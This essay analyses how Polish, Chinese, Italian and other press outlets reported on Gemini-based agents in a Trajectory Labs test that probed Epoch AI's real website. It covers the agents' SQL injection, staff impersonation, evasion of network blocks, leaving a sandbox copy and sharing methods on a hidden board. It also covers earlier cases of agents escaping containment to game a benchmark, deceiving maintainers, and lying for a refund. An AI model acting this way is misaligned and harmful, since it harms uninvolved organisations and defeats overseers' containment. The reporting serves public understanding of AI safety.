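The best argument for "out of control" rests on how people use the phrase about fires. They call a fire out of control when efforts to contain it have failed so far, even if more water would eventually put it out. In the second round, Trajectory Labs tried one measure after another, and agents got past each of them. These blocks also mattered outside the experiment, because the two organisations had agreed to keep the agents off the live site and Epoch AI was relying on the blocks to work. Meanwhile, the agents were exchanging methods on a message board that apparently nobody had noticed. Trajectory Labs then suspended all its tests, which it would have had little reason to do if it had been comfortably in control of the experiment.

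Platformer's *a big week for ai denialism* supports part of this argument. The newsletter essay was prompted by an earlier attack, in which OpenAI left its models unattended for days and they broke into another company. Its writer accepts that attributing intent to models can absolve the people who built them, but argues that a laboratory can be responsible for what its models do even though they "are not fully under the control of their makers". Likewise, Trajectory Labs' mistakes are no reason to deny that its agents were hard to contain.

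This is a good argument that the test got out of control, but a weaker one that Gemini did. The suspension could mean that the agents had overwhelmed Trajectory Labs, or that the company had realised its procedure put other people at risk. Its admissions about consent and missing safeguards make the second explanation likelier. The agents did keep looking for new routes to the live site, but the testers had ordered them to persist, so in that respect they were following instructions.

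IT Home's headline is therefore the easiest of the headlines about control to defend, at least up to the colon. That part attributes the failure to an experiment whose operators could not keep it off someone else's website. The part after the colon is less careful, because 擅自 ("without authorization") again suggests that the agents had exceeded their orders.

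## How articles explained the agents' behaviour

All the known press headlines name Gemini, and none names Trajectory Labs. By contrast, the titles and summary of Epoch AI's report mention neither Google nor Gemini, and the summary describes three events "involving Trajectory Labs". Epoch AI had not verified which model ran the agents, so it may have been acting out of caution more than assigning blame. Journalists naturally prefer a name their readers know, but people who see only the headlines learn whose model the agents used, not which company ran them and set their task. The longer title of Tróia's Portuguese article even calls them Google's agents, as if Google had been running them.

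### Where the instructions appear

Four facts matter most for deciding who was responsible: the task was impossible, Trajectory Labs ordered the agents never to stop, it did not tell them to hack or impersonate anyone, and it later admitted faults in its own procedure. No headline mentions any of these facts, and neither does Tróia's summary. In the table, "opening" means an article's introduction or first paragraph.

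| Article | Impossible task | Order never to stop | No order to hack or impersonate | Tester's admissions | Who or what seems responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geekweek Interia | Opening ("seemingly" impossible), then body | Body | Not in headline, opening or bullet-point summary | Not in headline, opening or bullet-point summary | The model, prompted by its task |
| IT Home | Opening | Body, 2nd paragraph | Body, 15th of 19 paragraphs | Body, 15th of 19 paragraphs | The model, then near the end the tester |
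| DoNews | Nowhere | Opening | Nowhere | Nowhere | The order, and a lack of testing standards |
| Punto Informatico | Body, 2nd paragraph | Nowhere | Nowhere | Nowhere | The model and its protections |

The AI-generated DoNews newsflash is the only article to mention the "never stop" instruction in its opening, but it does so misleadingly. It describes the agents as probing Epoch AI's website after receiving the instruction, and does not mention what their task was. A reader could easily conclude that Trajectory Labs had ordered them to attack the site and keep attacking it.

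DoNews ends its newsflash by blaming the incident on a lack of standards for AI safety tests. This explanation probably comes from Trajectory Labs' blog post. In IT Home's article, the company admits its mistakes and, in the next paragraph, points out that the whole industry has no common standard. DoNews left out the company's mistakes.

In the Italian article, Luca Colantuoni leaves out the order and the admissions. He mentions consent only once, when he writes that Epoch AI agreed to let the tests continue on a local copy of its site. He does not say that Trajectory Labs had not asked before the first round, so Epoch AI looks like a cooperative partner whose website happened to come under attack. Trajectory Labs appears mainly as the company that blocks one route after another.

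Colantuoni concludes from the test that protections against misalignment are ineffective. Google is the only company he presents as having something to fix, since his first paragraph ends by saying that Google was informed, without saying whether it has improved the protections. He does not explicitly blame the company.

He may also have misunderstood which protections the test involved. Google's safety report lists the inference-time safeguards that Trajectory Labs probably left on separately from "AI control", which usually means limiting the harm a model can do if it does not behave as intended. Those safeguards could have been aimed largely at customers with bad intentions, and asking for the answers to some mathematics problems does not suggest bad intentions.

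### The Polish article

Krzysztof Sulikowski writes in his second sentence that the AI received a task that was "z pozoru" ("seemingly") impossible, "co skłoniło ją do" ("which prompted it to") attempt SQL injection, impersonate staff, escape from the test environment and get round network blocks.

This sentence puts much of the blame on the task, more than the headline above it suggests, but does not mention who set the task. The word "seemingly" is also wrong, because the problems did not exist and nobody could have found official answers to them. It implies that the task was only very hard and that the agents might have completed it by breaking in.

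Trajectory Labs' researchers first appear in the third sentence, where they discover the agents' message board, and the company suspends its experiments in the fourth. Readers who stopped there would not learn about the order never to give up. They could work out that Trajectory Labs had been running the tests, but would mostly remember it as the company that caught the agents and suspended the experiments.

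The bullet-point summary that follows omits the task. It describes the programs as getting round the blocks "samodzielnie" ("by themselves"). That is true in the sense that nobody guided each step, but without mention of the instructions, it sounds as if the whole project had been the agents' idea.

Sulikowski's article at first presents the software as naughty. In the first full paragraph under a subheading about AI doing everything to achieve a goal, Sulikowski asks whether readers had thought that new software would be "grzeczne" after earlier scandals. Polish parents use this word for well-behaved children. Sulikowski answers that the software "literally" was not choosy about its methods.

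The next two paragraphs are much better. Sulikowski now calls the task impossible, not "seemingly" impossible, and explains that the agents had to find official answers to non-existent problems. He then writes that the experiment consisted of repeatedly instructing the agents never to give up and never to stop. This strong wording makes the order the essence of the experiment rather than one of its settings. Anyone who reads this far has a good alternative to the explanation in the subheading.

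Sulikowski also prints the order in bold, along with the description of the test, so someone skimming the page may notice the instructions without reading the paragraphs around them.

### The Chinese article

IT Home's opening paragraph describes the task more accurately than the Polish opening does. It calls the task impossible and specifies that the agents were looking for answers to problems that do not exist. A reader who stopped here would know that the agents could never have succeeded, which the Polish opening obscures, but would probably find it bizarre that 40 agents attacked a website for something that wasn't there.

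The explanation starts in the second paragraph, which mentions the order never to stop or give up. The third adds that the researchers had "故意" ("deliberately") asked for answers to problems that do not exist. The 凤凰网 copy also uses this third paragraph as the page's description, which a search engine may show under the headline. Some people who never open the article may therefore learn that the researchers deliberately gave the agents an impossible task.

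The next eleven paragraphs recount what the agents did and don't mention the order again. Two of them begin with "然而" ("however") and report that the agents "仍然" ("still") tried to get round their restrictions in a new environment. The paragraph about the message board begins with "更令人意外的是" ("even more surprisingly"). It is fair to call the message board surprising, but these expressions also present the agents' persistence as unexpected, which it was not, because Trajectory Labs had ordered them never to stop.

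IT Home also uses bold type differently from Sulikowski. It bolds passages describing the search for passwords, the false messages and SQL injection, and the sharing of methods on the message board. None of these passages is about the instructions, so a skimming reader reads only about the misconduct.

The tester's denial and admissions both come in the fifteenth paragraph. In the seventh paragraph, the two organisations agree to move the tests to a local copy. The remark about consent makes this look less like ordinary cooperation and more like Epoch AI helping to repair an arrangement it had never agreed to.

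This late placement may not be deliberate, since IT Home tells the story in order and ends with the company's conclusions, as many news articles do. But a reader who stops halfway will miss the admissions, despite having read everything important about the instructions.

The company's admissions in that paragraph are also more credible than its denial that it told the agents to hack. A company has little reason to invent faults in its own procedure, whereas the denial protects its reputation. The denial is probably true, since an explicit order to hack would have spoiled a test of whether the model would cross limits by itself, but Epoch AI could not have confirmed it from its server records. Publishing the complete instructions would show whether it is true.

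IT Home then ends its article with Trajectory Labs' advice to other researchers, the company's plan for safety standards and its hope that others will avoid the same mistakes. Readers who finish the article are likely to see the company as careless but candid.

### Sentences about motives

Sulikowski writes in his headline that an agent will do anything to achieve its goal, and asks in a picture caption whether the agents will stop at nothing. "Goal" is a reasonable word here, since the agents' actions make sense as steps towards finding the answers, but Trajectory Labs had supplied the goal. The Polish phrase, "by osiągnąć cel", has no word for "its" and could equally well mean "to achieve the goal". English readers of a translation with "its" might think the agent had an ambition of its own.

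The word "anything" is harder to defend. In the tests, some agents tried SQL injection, false identities and forbidden network routes, but a handful of tests on one task could not show that an agent would do whatever it took.

IT Home's article attributes motives less openly, through its choice of words. It uses "谎称" ("falsely claimed") for agents that presented themselves as engineers, and "主动" ("on their own initiative") for those that looked up the real site's address. Both words describe the behaviour fairly, since an agent is not an engineer and no one seems to have told the agents to look up the address. But they don't explain why the agents did these things, and neither IT Home nor Colantuoni quotes the agents' messages or reasoning, which would be the obvious evidence of their motives.

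In Techdirt, Glyn Moody quotes a description of an earlier incident which is more careful on this point. It reported that agents made an account that imitated a wiki administrator's username, and added in brackets that they did this "for unknown reasons". More caveats of this kind would have improved the November articles.

### What the tests show about the model

Two of the writers generalise from the incident. Sulikowski makes a claim about what AI will do, and Colantuoni writes that AI agents "riescono spesso" ("often manage") to get round protections and reach real sites. The articles quote nothing from Trajectory Labs that goes this far. The company's general statement is about the risks of testing capable agents, and Epoch AI's summary covers only particular events in October.

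A single case is enough to show that Google's safeguards do not always prevent attempted exploits. Claiming that this happens often requires a rate, and a test designed to provoke the behaviour cannot show the rate in ordinary use.

Trajectory Labs could have tested how much the order never to stop contributed by giving some agents the same impossible task without the order, and others the order with a solvable task. The known articles mention no such comparison. They describe changes to the environment but not to the task or the order, so the agents' persistence in all three rounds is weak evidence that they would have behaved the same way without the order.

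After its own agents misbehaved in a test earlier in the year, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked readers to interpret the incident "with caution and nuance" and attributed the behaviour partly to the way it had designed the evaluation. It added that the models were not commercially available in the configurations it had tested, and that there was no clear indication of similar activity outside tests. Trajectory Labs seems to have used a model that Google had already released, so it could not offer quite the same reassurance about availability. AISI's caution about test design applies at least as strongly to the Trajectory Labs test, which gave the agents an impossible task and ordered them never to give up.

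Some evidence suggests that impossible tasks cause trouble for other models too. In Vals AI's *How Far Will AI Assistants Go for a Refund They Can't Get?* (2026), researchers asked six AI assistants to recover £350 for a train ticket after the 28-day claims deadline had passed. The assistants could read the live web and email, but the researchers intercepted every outgoing message and had simulated recipients answer.

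Grok 4.7 sent 187 messages in 15 simulated days, 50 of them to the office of a member of parliament. Fable 5.1 told five organisations about the user's mother's illness and falsely blamed it for the late claim. Gemini 3.8 Flash invented excuses for why the user could not complete a bank's identity checks, saying first that she was abroad and then that she was in a remote area. Three of the assistants threatened court proceedings.

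This is much milder than SQL injection, and the refund task differs too much from the Trajectory Labs test for a direct comparison. Still, the result makes it less likely that dishonesty under pressure is unique to Gemini 4 Argon, which readers of the headlines might assume. It also shows that testers can study such behaviour without letting the agents' messages reach real people. Vals AI published its results on 15 October, the same month that Trajectory Labs' agents were writing to Epoch AI's staff.

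### Google's response

No statement by Google about the Trajectory Labs tests has turned up, although the company may have made one. Its known publications on the model's safety came too early to be a response. Dragan and Popa (2026) introduced Google's approach in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* on 13 October, the day the model was released, and the company also published its longer safety report in October.

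In September, Google defended an earlier Gemini model after news broke of the May incident at three companies. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google Gemini Got Into 3 Real Companies' Sites in a Test* (2026), which relays reporting by The Verge and the Wall Street Journal, Google called the incident "mistaken identity" and not misalignment. Google's Heather Adkins said that the model had thought the websites were part of the test and that it had stopped in all three cases. "In this case, the model acted appropriately," she said.

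AFP also relayed the remark that the model had stopped to newspapers, including Deccan Chronicle, which published it in *Google’s Gemini AI Carried Out Cyberattacks, Guessed Passwords* (2026). The November articles by IT Home and Colantuoni included no explanation from Google.

The September defence, that a real site was mistaken for part of a test, would not work well for the November incident. Some of the agents recognised that the local copy was a copy and went looking for the real website, and they did not stop. Google could still point to the order never to stop, and argue that the test was unrepresentative.

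### Whether the order excuses the model

Scientific American presented both sides of this argument in an article about earlier incidents. Mitchell, one of the experts it quoted, objected to describing such an AI as "going rogue" because this can hide the human decisions that made an incident possible. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Mitchell said. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI models, was more concerned about the routes the agents repeatedly chose.

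Mitchell's emphasis on human decisions fits the November case well. Trajectory Labs chose the task and the order, and without the order many of the agents might have answered that the problems did not exist.

But the quotation about hacking fits this case less well. The earlier agents had been built to find software exploits, whereas Trajectory Labs asked for answers to mathematics problems. The order was to persist, and it didn't specify how. The agents could have obeyed it by searching public web pages forever, which would have been useless but harmless. If about half of the agents never started probing the site, as the two published counts may imply, the order is at most part of the explanation.

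The case for blaming the model requires only that it should have declined certain steps, such as entering database commands or writing to Epoch AI's staff under an employee's name. Looking for answers on a public website is harmless, and a safe agent could have continued doing so indefinitely. Google cannot choose how its customers phrase their requests, and some customers will unknowingly ask for impossible things, such as a refund after the deadline, so safeguards are of little use if they fail when a customer types NEVER in capitals.

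Google's own September standard supports the same conclusion. If Adkins was right that a model acts appropriately when it stops, then a model that keeps looking for a way back to the real site is not acting appropriately, whatever its instructions.

The order may well explain much of what happened, but it does not excuse the model. Trajectory Labs also seems to have expected the model to decline such steps, so its admission that it relied too heavily on the built-in safeguards counts against both companies. Colantuoni reported only that the protections had failed, and DoNews reported only that the testing lacked standards.

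## How articles reported scale, harm and uncertainty

The articles cover the agents' activity much better than what the agents obtained from it. IT Home's article, which 凤凰网 republished, gives the exact number of requests the agents made. But neither that article nor the Italian one mentions Epoch AI's statement that "No private data was accessed."

### The number of agents

IT Home reports that about 40 agents began probing the real website and attributes the figure to Trajectory Labs. Its headline omits "about" and describes the 40 agents as "attacking" the site, a stronger verb than "probing". In Punto Informatico, Luca Colantuoni writes that the researchers used 80 agents.

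Both figures may be correct, but Colantuoni goes on to describe all 80 agents as looking for administrators' credentials, attempting SQL injection and impersonating staff. His next sentence begins "Invece hanno iniziato a cercare" ("Instead they began to look for"), and "they" can only mean the 80 agents in the previous sentence. If only about 40 did any probing, he has doubled the number of agents that misbehaved, which he could have avoided by writing "some of them".

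No known article gives the proportion of agents that probed the site, which is more informative than either count. Trajectory Labs decided how many agents to run, so the number that probed the site depends partly on the size of its experiment. If it had started 800 agents and half of them had probed the site, newspapers could have run headlines about 400 attackers, even though the model would have been no more dangerous.

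The "about" that IT Home's headline drops may be there because a company knows exactly how many agents it started but has to judge which of them were probing. An agent that requests a login page might be looking for a way in, or it might be following every link on the site in search of the answers. Because the count depends on such judgements, an exact number would overstate its certainty.

### Requests and messages

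The figure of 36,411 requests seems much more reliable, since software can count requests automatically, but it does not measure harm. A request is a message from one computer to another for data or an action, and most requests on the web are harmless. SQL injection attempts also arrive as requests, so the total may include attacks. IT Home mentions such attempts but does not count them, so the number of attacks is unknown. Even an exact number would be a poor measure of harm, because a single successful injection can do more harm than thousands of failed ones.

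The figure of 36,411 is not a total for the whole first round, because it covers only the three hours after Epoch AI opened its hotline. It leaves out the earlier activity that had made Epoch AI suspicious. IT Home also does not explain what happened between the end of those three hours and the next morning, when Trajectory Labs got in touch. The agents may have stopped, or their later activity may not have been counted.

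IT Home calls the unexplained interface that received the requests a 接口, probably a translation of "endpoint", an address at which a program accepts requests. The "researchers" who set it up may have been Trajectory Labs' own, because the article uses that word for Trajectory Labs' people wherever the meaning is clear, and calls Epoch AI's people "staff". The interface may have been the proxy, a relay for network traffic, that Trajectory Labs later reconfigured to block direct connections to Epoch AI. If so, some of the requests may have gone to other websites.

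If the interface was the hotline instead, the agents made about 75 requests for every message they sent. Such a high ratio is plausible, because a program waiting for a reply often checks the server repeatedly.

The pace was unremarkable for software. If 40 agents produced all the traffic, each made about 910 requests, or one every 12 seconds. With 80 agents, it would be one every 24 seconds. Attackers trying to knock a website offline send far more traffic, and no known article reports that Epoch AI's site slowed down.

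The 487 messages are easier to interpret, since an agent had to compose each one. IT Home doesn't report how many impersonated employees or how many involved agents posing as engineers, and it doesn't make clear whether these two kinds account for all 487.

DoNews's AI-written newsflash describes all 487 messages as 伪装消息 ("disguised messages"). This changes the meaning, because Epoch AI had set up the hotline for AI agents and an agent could have used it honestly, for instance to ask where the answers were. If some did, the newsflash mislabels honest questions as deception.

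The table compares the figures in the four articles. For Geekweek Interia, it covers the headline, opening and bullet-point summary.

| Figure | IT Home | DoNews | Punto Informatico | Geekweek Interia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | About 40 (headline: 40) | Dropped | 80 | None |
| Requests | 36,411 | Rounded to 36,000 | Dropped | None |
| Messages | 487, some impersonating employees | 487, all "disguised" | Dropped | None |
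| Period | Three hours after the hotline opened | Three hours, with no starting point | Dropped | None |
| Non-existent problems | No number | Not mentioned | Ten | No number |

Rounding the requests to 36,000 does no harm. Chinese writers usually count large numbers in units of ten thousand, and 3.6万 is easier to read than 36,411. Colantuoni left out the requests, which is also harmless and perhaps helpful, because most readers would have taken the unexplained number for a count of attacks.

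Epoch AI's summary gives a different figure, three events in October. None of the four articles uses this figure in its headline or opening. The Polish writer, Krzysztof Sulikowski, refers to "a series of incidents" and writes that the agents tried "wielokrotnie" ("many times") to break in. Both phrases are consistent with Epoch AI's count, since one event could include hundreds of attempts, but readers can't tell from them how many separate events there were.

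### What the agents reached

Epoch AI's list of publications, *Our latest work*, dates the incident report to 13 November and includes the statement about private data directly under the title. The same sentence is in the description that can appear when somebody shares a link to the report. A journalist could therefore have read the statement without opening the report, four days before the Italian and Chinese articles came out.

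The statement is narrower than a claim that the agents did no harm. It would still be true if the agents had read any number of public pages. It also doesn't cover changes to the site or the time spent by Epoch AI's staff, who had to notice the agents, set up the hotline and presumably read at least some of the messages, a few of which were sent under their colleagues' names. No known article reports damage to the site or discusses the staff's time.

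IT Home, DoNews and Punto Informatico omit the statement. Geekweek Interia leaves it out of the titles, opening and bullet points, where it would have been most useful because the social media title is about an attempt to steal data.

The omission is less serious because all four articles describe attempts, and readers who learn that somebody "tried to steal" something will normally assume that the theft failed. No article claims that the agents took private data from Epoch AI.

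IT Home's article, however, reports that the agents also succeeded in reconnecting to the real site, retrieving its content through an outside service and obtaining credentials. Its readers can therefore no longer assume that the search for passwords failed, and a sentence about private data would have helped them a great deal.

The wording of IT Home's Chinese article and Colantuoni's Italian one could easily lead readers to think the agents got beyond the sites' public pages. The Chinese 访问 and the Italian *accedere* can both mean no more than visiting a web page. But IT Home writes in its first sentence that the agents used unauthorised means to 访问 a real organisation's "systems", which sounds like much more than its website. It also writes that the agents regained 页面访问权限, roughly "page access rights", after switching to a second IP address, as if they had needed an account. Colantuoni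 writes in the introduction that the agents found a way to *accedere* to real sites without authorisation, and Italian websites often label the login button "Accedi".

Colantuoni partly corrects this impression by describing both the site and the retrieved content as public. A careful reader could infer from his article that the agents were fetching pages anyone could read, by a route Trajectory Labs had tried to close. IT Home's article doesn't use the word "public" or include Epoch AI's statement.

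The Polish phrases are mostly fair. Sulikowski opens by writing that the agents tried to break into Epoch AI's servers ("włamać się na serwery"). "Break into" is reasonable because the agents did attempt SQL injection, and people often use "server" loosely for whatever is behind a web page. Sulikowski later writes that they tried to break into the organisation's website ("na stronę internetową"), which is a better description because it doesn't suggest that the agents were trying to take over the machines themselves.

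The Polish title refers to stealing data, but the article uses milder wording, saying the agents "szukały wrażliwych danych" ("looked for sensitive data"). Chinese coverage also varied: IT Home has the agents trying to 获取 ("obtain") passwords and logs, while the DoNews newsflash has them trying to 窃取 ("steal") them. "Steal" is fair for administrators' passwords, which nobody at Epoch AI would have handed over, but less clearly right for evaluation logs, since some evaluators publish theirs. The facts are the same, but "steal" is more likely to make a reader think of a crime.

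### The credentials from the weakened site

IT Home reported that one agent, using another's tip, obtained credentials from a deliberately vulnerable version of Epoch AI's website. In Chinese, the phrase for "deliberately set up vulnerable version" takes nine characters, 故意设置的脆弱版本. Without them, the sentence would still be grammatical, but it would become a serious false report that the agents had beaten the security of Epoch AI's real website.

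IT Home mentions the vulnerable version only in the sentence about the tip. In the next sentence, another agent obtains credentials and opens a page. Anyone who quoted that sentence alone would make the same mistake, because they would appear to be reporting a break-in.

The difference matters a great deal for Epoch AI because stolen credentials for the real site would contradict its statement about private data. Its staff would also have had to change passwords and find out what the account could open, perhaps including the FrontierMath answers. If the credentials were for the vulnerable version, the result is still bad news about what the model was willing to do, because an agent not only looked for credentials but used some it found. But it has no bearing on how secure Epoch AI's real systems were.

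None of the known articles reports the credentials example as a real breach. Punto Informatico and DoNews leave it out. The DoNews newsflash never mentions that there was a copy of the site, so everything in it appears to happen on Epoch AI's real website. If DoNews had included the credentials example, that would have appeared to happen there too.

The attempts to get past a CAPTCHA did lose their context in this way. IT Home mentions them right after the credentials, in its paragraph about the vulnerable version, but doesn't say where the CAPTCHA was. DoNews places them, along with SQL injection, in the three hours of activity on the real site. A failed CAPTCHA attempt is minor, but the change shows how easily reports can move an event from a later test into the first one.

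IT Home's own headline also leaves out the copy, describing 40 agents attacking a real website and sharing 漏洞 ("vulnerabilities") with one another. The only shared vulnerability the article describes in any detail was in the version that the testers had deliberately weakened, but a reader of the headline would naturally assume that the agents had found vulnerabilities in the real site.

In the opening of his Geekweek Interia article, Sulikowski writes that the agents made a message board for exchanging "metod łamania zabezpieczeń" ("methods of breaking security"). A bullet point a few lines below adds "organizacji badawczej" ("of the research organisation"). Sulikowski uses that description for Epoch AI and calls Trajectory Labs a company, so the bullet point suggests that the agents had working methods against Epoch AI's real defences. No other known account supports this, and the bullet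 point may simply be a hastily written summary.

### Which model it was

Epoch AI's caveat that it had not verified the models appears only in Sulikowski's article, in the third paragraph under his subheading. Before that point, the headline, opening, picture caption and first bullet point all name Gemini without qualification, and many readers will stop reading before they reach the caveat.

IT Home, Punto Informatico and DoNews state as fact that the agents ran on Gemini 4 Argon. This is very probably true, so omitting the uncertainty is much less serious than omitting the statement about private data. Without that statement, readers can't tell whether anyone suffered a breach.

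It still matters who identified the model. Adding "Trajectory Labs said" would have shown readers that the tester had named Google's model and that the target had not confirmed it. IT Home attributes the number of agents to Trajectory Labs but not the name of the model, although a mistake about the name would harm Google far more than a mistake about the number. Colantuoni's article depends on the identification even more, because its headline makes a general claim about what Gemini 4 Argon agents can do.

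Both missing statements, about private data and about the model, come from Epoch AI, whose report the Italian and Chinese writers probably hadn't read, so the omissions may not have been deliberate. In the table, "opening" again includes the headline and bullet points.

| Article | No private data accessed | Copy of the site | Credentials example | Identity of the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IT Home | Not mentioned | Body, 7th paragraph | Yes, from the weakened version | Stated as fact |
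| DoNews | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Stated as fact |
| Punto Informatico | Not mentioned | Body, 3rd paragraph | Not mentioned | Stated as fact |
| Geekweek Interia | Not in opening | Not in opening | Not in opening | Fact in opening, caveat in body |

### Advice and promises

Two of the articles are also more definite than IT Home about what should happen next. Trajectory Labs advised other researchers to use fully isolated environments. Colantuoni writes that always using them is "l'unica soluzione" ("the only solution"), which rules out alternatives such as asking the website's owner for permission and supervising the agents closely. He doesn't attribute the recommendation to anyone. He sensibly adds that testers should check such environments for vulnerabilities an agent could exploit.

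DoNews reported in a newsflash that Trajectory Labs had promised (承诺) to establish "sandbox standards" and safety guidelines, when the company had only begun drafting its safety standards. It may well finish them, but a draft by one small company is far from an established standard.

DoNews carries a disclaimer about AI-generated text, and Geekweek Interia warns of possible errors in the AI-generated audio version of Sulikowski's article. General warnings like these don't help readers much with particular facts. A reader of the newsflash can't tell from the disclaimer that the 36,000 requests are a harmless rounding but the 487 "disguised" messages are not.

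## How earlier AI incidents shaped the coverage

By November 2026, journalists had been writing for four months about AI agents that attacked real organisations during tests. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and a British government institute had each acknowledged at least one case. On 16 November, probably the day Bleeping Computer published its article on the Trajectory Labs tests, California sued OpenAI over what Linford (2026) called "80 loss-of-control incidents" in *California takes OpenAI's AI agent testing to court*. Journalists who wrote about the Trajectory Labs tests that week could therefore treat them as a familiar kind of incident.

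### Three earlier incidents

The July incident was by far the largest. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark that scores AI models on exploiting weaknesses in software. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible because the weakness in question did not actually allow an attack. Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research later spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another had met on a message board they had made. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the benchmark's scoring program worked so that they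 could trick it.

The August case came from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise. In 10 of them, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people online to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. AISI had given the agents internet access on purpose and had switched off the developers' misuse filters.

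In September, Google confirmed that Gemini had entered three companies' systems in May, during a test by Irregular, an outside firm that evaluates the hacking abilities of AI models. The Axios article *Google's AI hacked three companies in testing* (Sabin, 2026) explains that Gemini's task was to retrieve information from the software of a fictional company, which had the same name as a real one. The model had internet access, which Irregular had not intended. In one case Gemini guessed passwords until it got in, and in the other two it found login details in a public repository.

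### The two Gemini incidents

The September and November stories are superficially similar. Both involve Gemini, an outside tester and real organisations that had not agreed to take part. The number three also appears in both, since the September story involved three companies and Epoch AI's summary of the November one lists three events.

| | Reported in September | Reported in November |
|---|---|---|
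| Date of the tests | May | October |
| Tester | Irregular | Trajectory Labs |
| Model | Gemini, exact model not known | Gemini 4 Argon, according to the tester |
| Internet access | Open by mistake | Open on purpose, later restricted, none in the last round |
| Instructions | Hack a fictional company | Find answers to non-existent problems and never stop |
| Result | Entered protected systems at three companies | Attempts only; no private data accessed, according to Epoch AI |
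| Behaviour on telling real from fake | Stopped, according to Google | Some agents left the copy for the real site |
| Disclosure | Google confirmed it after a newspaper asked | Tester and target each published a report |

The difference in instructions matters most for judging the model. Irregular had asked Gemini to hack, and Gemini hacked the wrong companies. Trajectory Labs had asked for answers to mathematics problems, and its agents went to the right organisation but, by the company's account, used methods nobody had told them to use. A model can make the May mistake while trying to stay within its task, but that explanation fits SQL injection and false identities less well.

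By Google's account, Gemini stopped in May when it could tell what was real, while some of the October agents went looking for the real site. This difference does not show that Google's newer model is less careful than the older one, because no report of the May test mentions an order never to stop. Google is also the only source for the claim that its model stopped in May, and journalists could not ask the three companies because they are unnamed. Epoch AI, by contrast, published its own report.

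The May incident was worse for the affected organisations because Gemini stopped only after it had got into protected systems. The October agents were more persistent, but nothing suggests that they reached anything private on Epoch AI's site.

The manner of disclosure also differed. An Irregular spokesperson said the firm had notified the AI companies in late July. Google confirmed the incident on 18 September, the day the Wall Street Journal reported it. The full headline of TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) adds that Google "kept it quiet for months". This is a little unfair if Google learned of the incident from Irregular, because less than two months had passed since the notification, though four had passed since the hacking. According to Bot Mutiny, Google's reason for keeping quiet was that it did not consider the incident an example of misalignment.

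Epoch AI published its report eleven days after Trajectory Labs suspended testing. Nearly all the November headlines are about what the agents did. They could not be about secrecy, as TechSpot's headline partly was, because no company had hidden anything for long.

### Whether any article merged the two

No article found so far confuses the incidents. An article that did would be easy to recognise, since it would mention Irregular, guessed passwords or three hacked companies in a story about Epoch AI. Luca Colantuoni's article and the DoNews newsflash leave out the September incident, and IT Home's account of the tests contains none of that incident's details.

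Readers could still confuse the two incidents. Someone who remembered from September that Gemini had hacked three companies, and saw a November headline about Gemini attacking a real website, would probably assume that Gemini had broken in again. Most of the articles mentioned neither the earlier case nor Epoch AI's statement about private data, so they did not correct this assumption. An automatic summary of several articles about Gemini and outside testers could contain the same mistake.

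Coverage that left out September also left out useful evidence. The Polish headline on Krzysztof Sulikowski's article says an agent will do everything to reach its goal, but if Google's account of the May test is right, Gemini agents had stopped short of their goal three times.

### From "breakout" to "escape"

The press began using the language of escape for a case that it fitted well. In July, OpenAI's agents found their own way out of closed environments. In August, Axios described how the agents had used message boards to get out of their sandbox and break into Hugging Face.

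By September, headline writers were using similar words for a weaker case. The word "breakout" appears in the headline of *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026), a Reuters text in the Straits Times based on the Wall Street Journal's reporting, and in the web address of the Journal's article. Moon wrote that Gemini had "also escaped its testing environment". Irregular had meant that environment to be closed, so the model did end up somewhere it was not supposed to be. But somebody had left the connection open, and Gemini did not have to bypass any safeguards to use it. Meta, whose model had been involved in a similar incident, said in August that its case involved no sandbox escape. Reuters included that denial near the end of its article.

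In November, Sulikowski listed escape from the test environment among the agents' methods, although the agents had started with permission to visit the real site. By then, "escape" had described agents that broke out, a model that found an open connection, and agents whose testers had connected them on purpose. Only the later rounds of the Trajectory Labs tests, with their redirects and blocks, are much like the July case.

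Russian coverage had moved in the same direction even earlier. On 8 August the Agency of Political News (АПН) ran a headline saying that the four largest AI developers had reported losing control of their models. The article notes that Anthropic's and Meta's models had internet access by mistake, which is a good reason not to list them beside OpenAI's. In early September the newspaper Izvestia ran the headline *ИИ-модель организовала «восстание» и кибервзлом без команды* (2026; "AI model organised an 'uprising' and a cyber break-in without a command"). Its summary of the Hugging Face attack says the neural networks had gone out of control, using nearly the same idiom that Sulikowski used in Polish eleven weeks later.

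None of this proves that Sulikowski borrowed the phrase. It is a common idiom in Polish, and an English article on the tests may have contained something similar. The earlier coverage probably made the phrase seem normal for a story about AI agents, so neither he nor an editor questioned whether it suited this one.

Headlines also linked the incidents with words such as "also", "latest" and "again". Moon's headline said that Gemini "also" escaped. The title Axios used for Sabin's article in social media links called Google "the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap". Scientific American's headline was *AI agents went rogue again*. These words are accurate, since there had been a series of incidents, but they encourage readers to picture each new incident as a repeat of the previous one.

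### Articles that kept the incidents apart

The August coverage shows that a journalist could report such a case seriously without calling it an escape. Scientific American's article states that the agents "did not break out of AISI's sandboxes" and that the institute had deliberately enabled internet access. It also quotes Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who complained that people were lumping different failures together. OpenAI's agents, he said, found a way out of containment, while Anthropic's and Meta's had internet access by accident and AISI's had it by design. In his view, the common factor was that nobody was monitoring the agents.

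The first round of the Trajectory Labs tests belongs with AISI's under that classification. It is less clear whether Martin's complaint about monitoring also applies, because the known articles do not establish whether anyone at Trajectory Labs was watching the night Epoch AI noticed the agents.

Ikeda (2026), in *AI Agents Turn to Hacking and Deception in AISI Security Tests*, made the same distinction for a business audience. He wrote that, unlike the agents in the Hugging Face attack, none of AISI's agents had needed to hack their way out to reach the internet. He thought the new element was the deception, and telling readers this was more useful than telling them that AI had escaped again.

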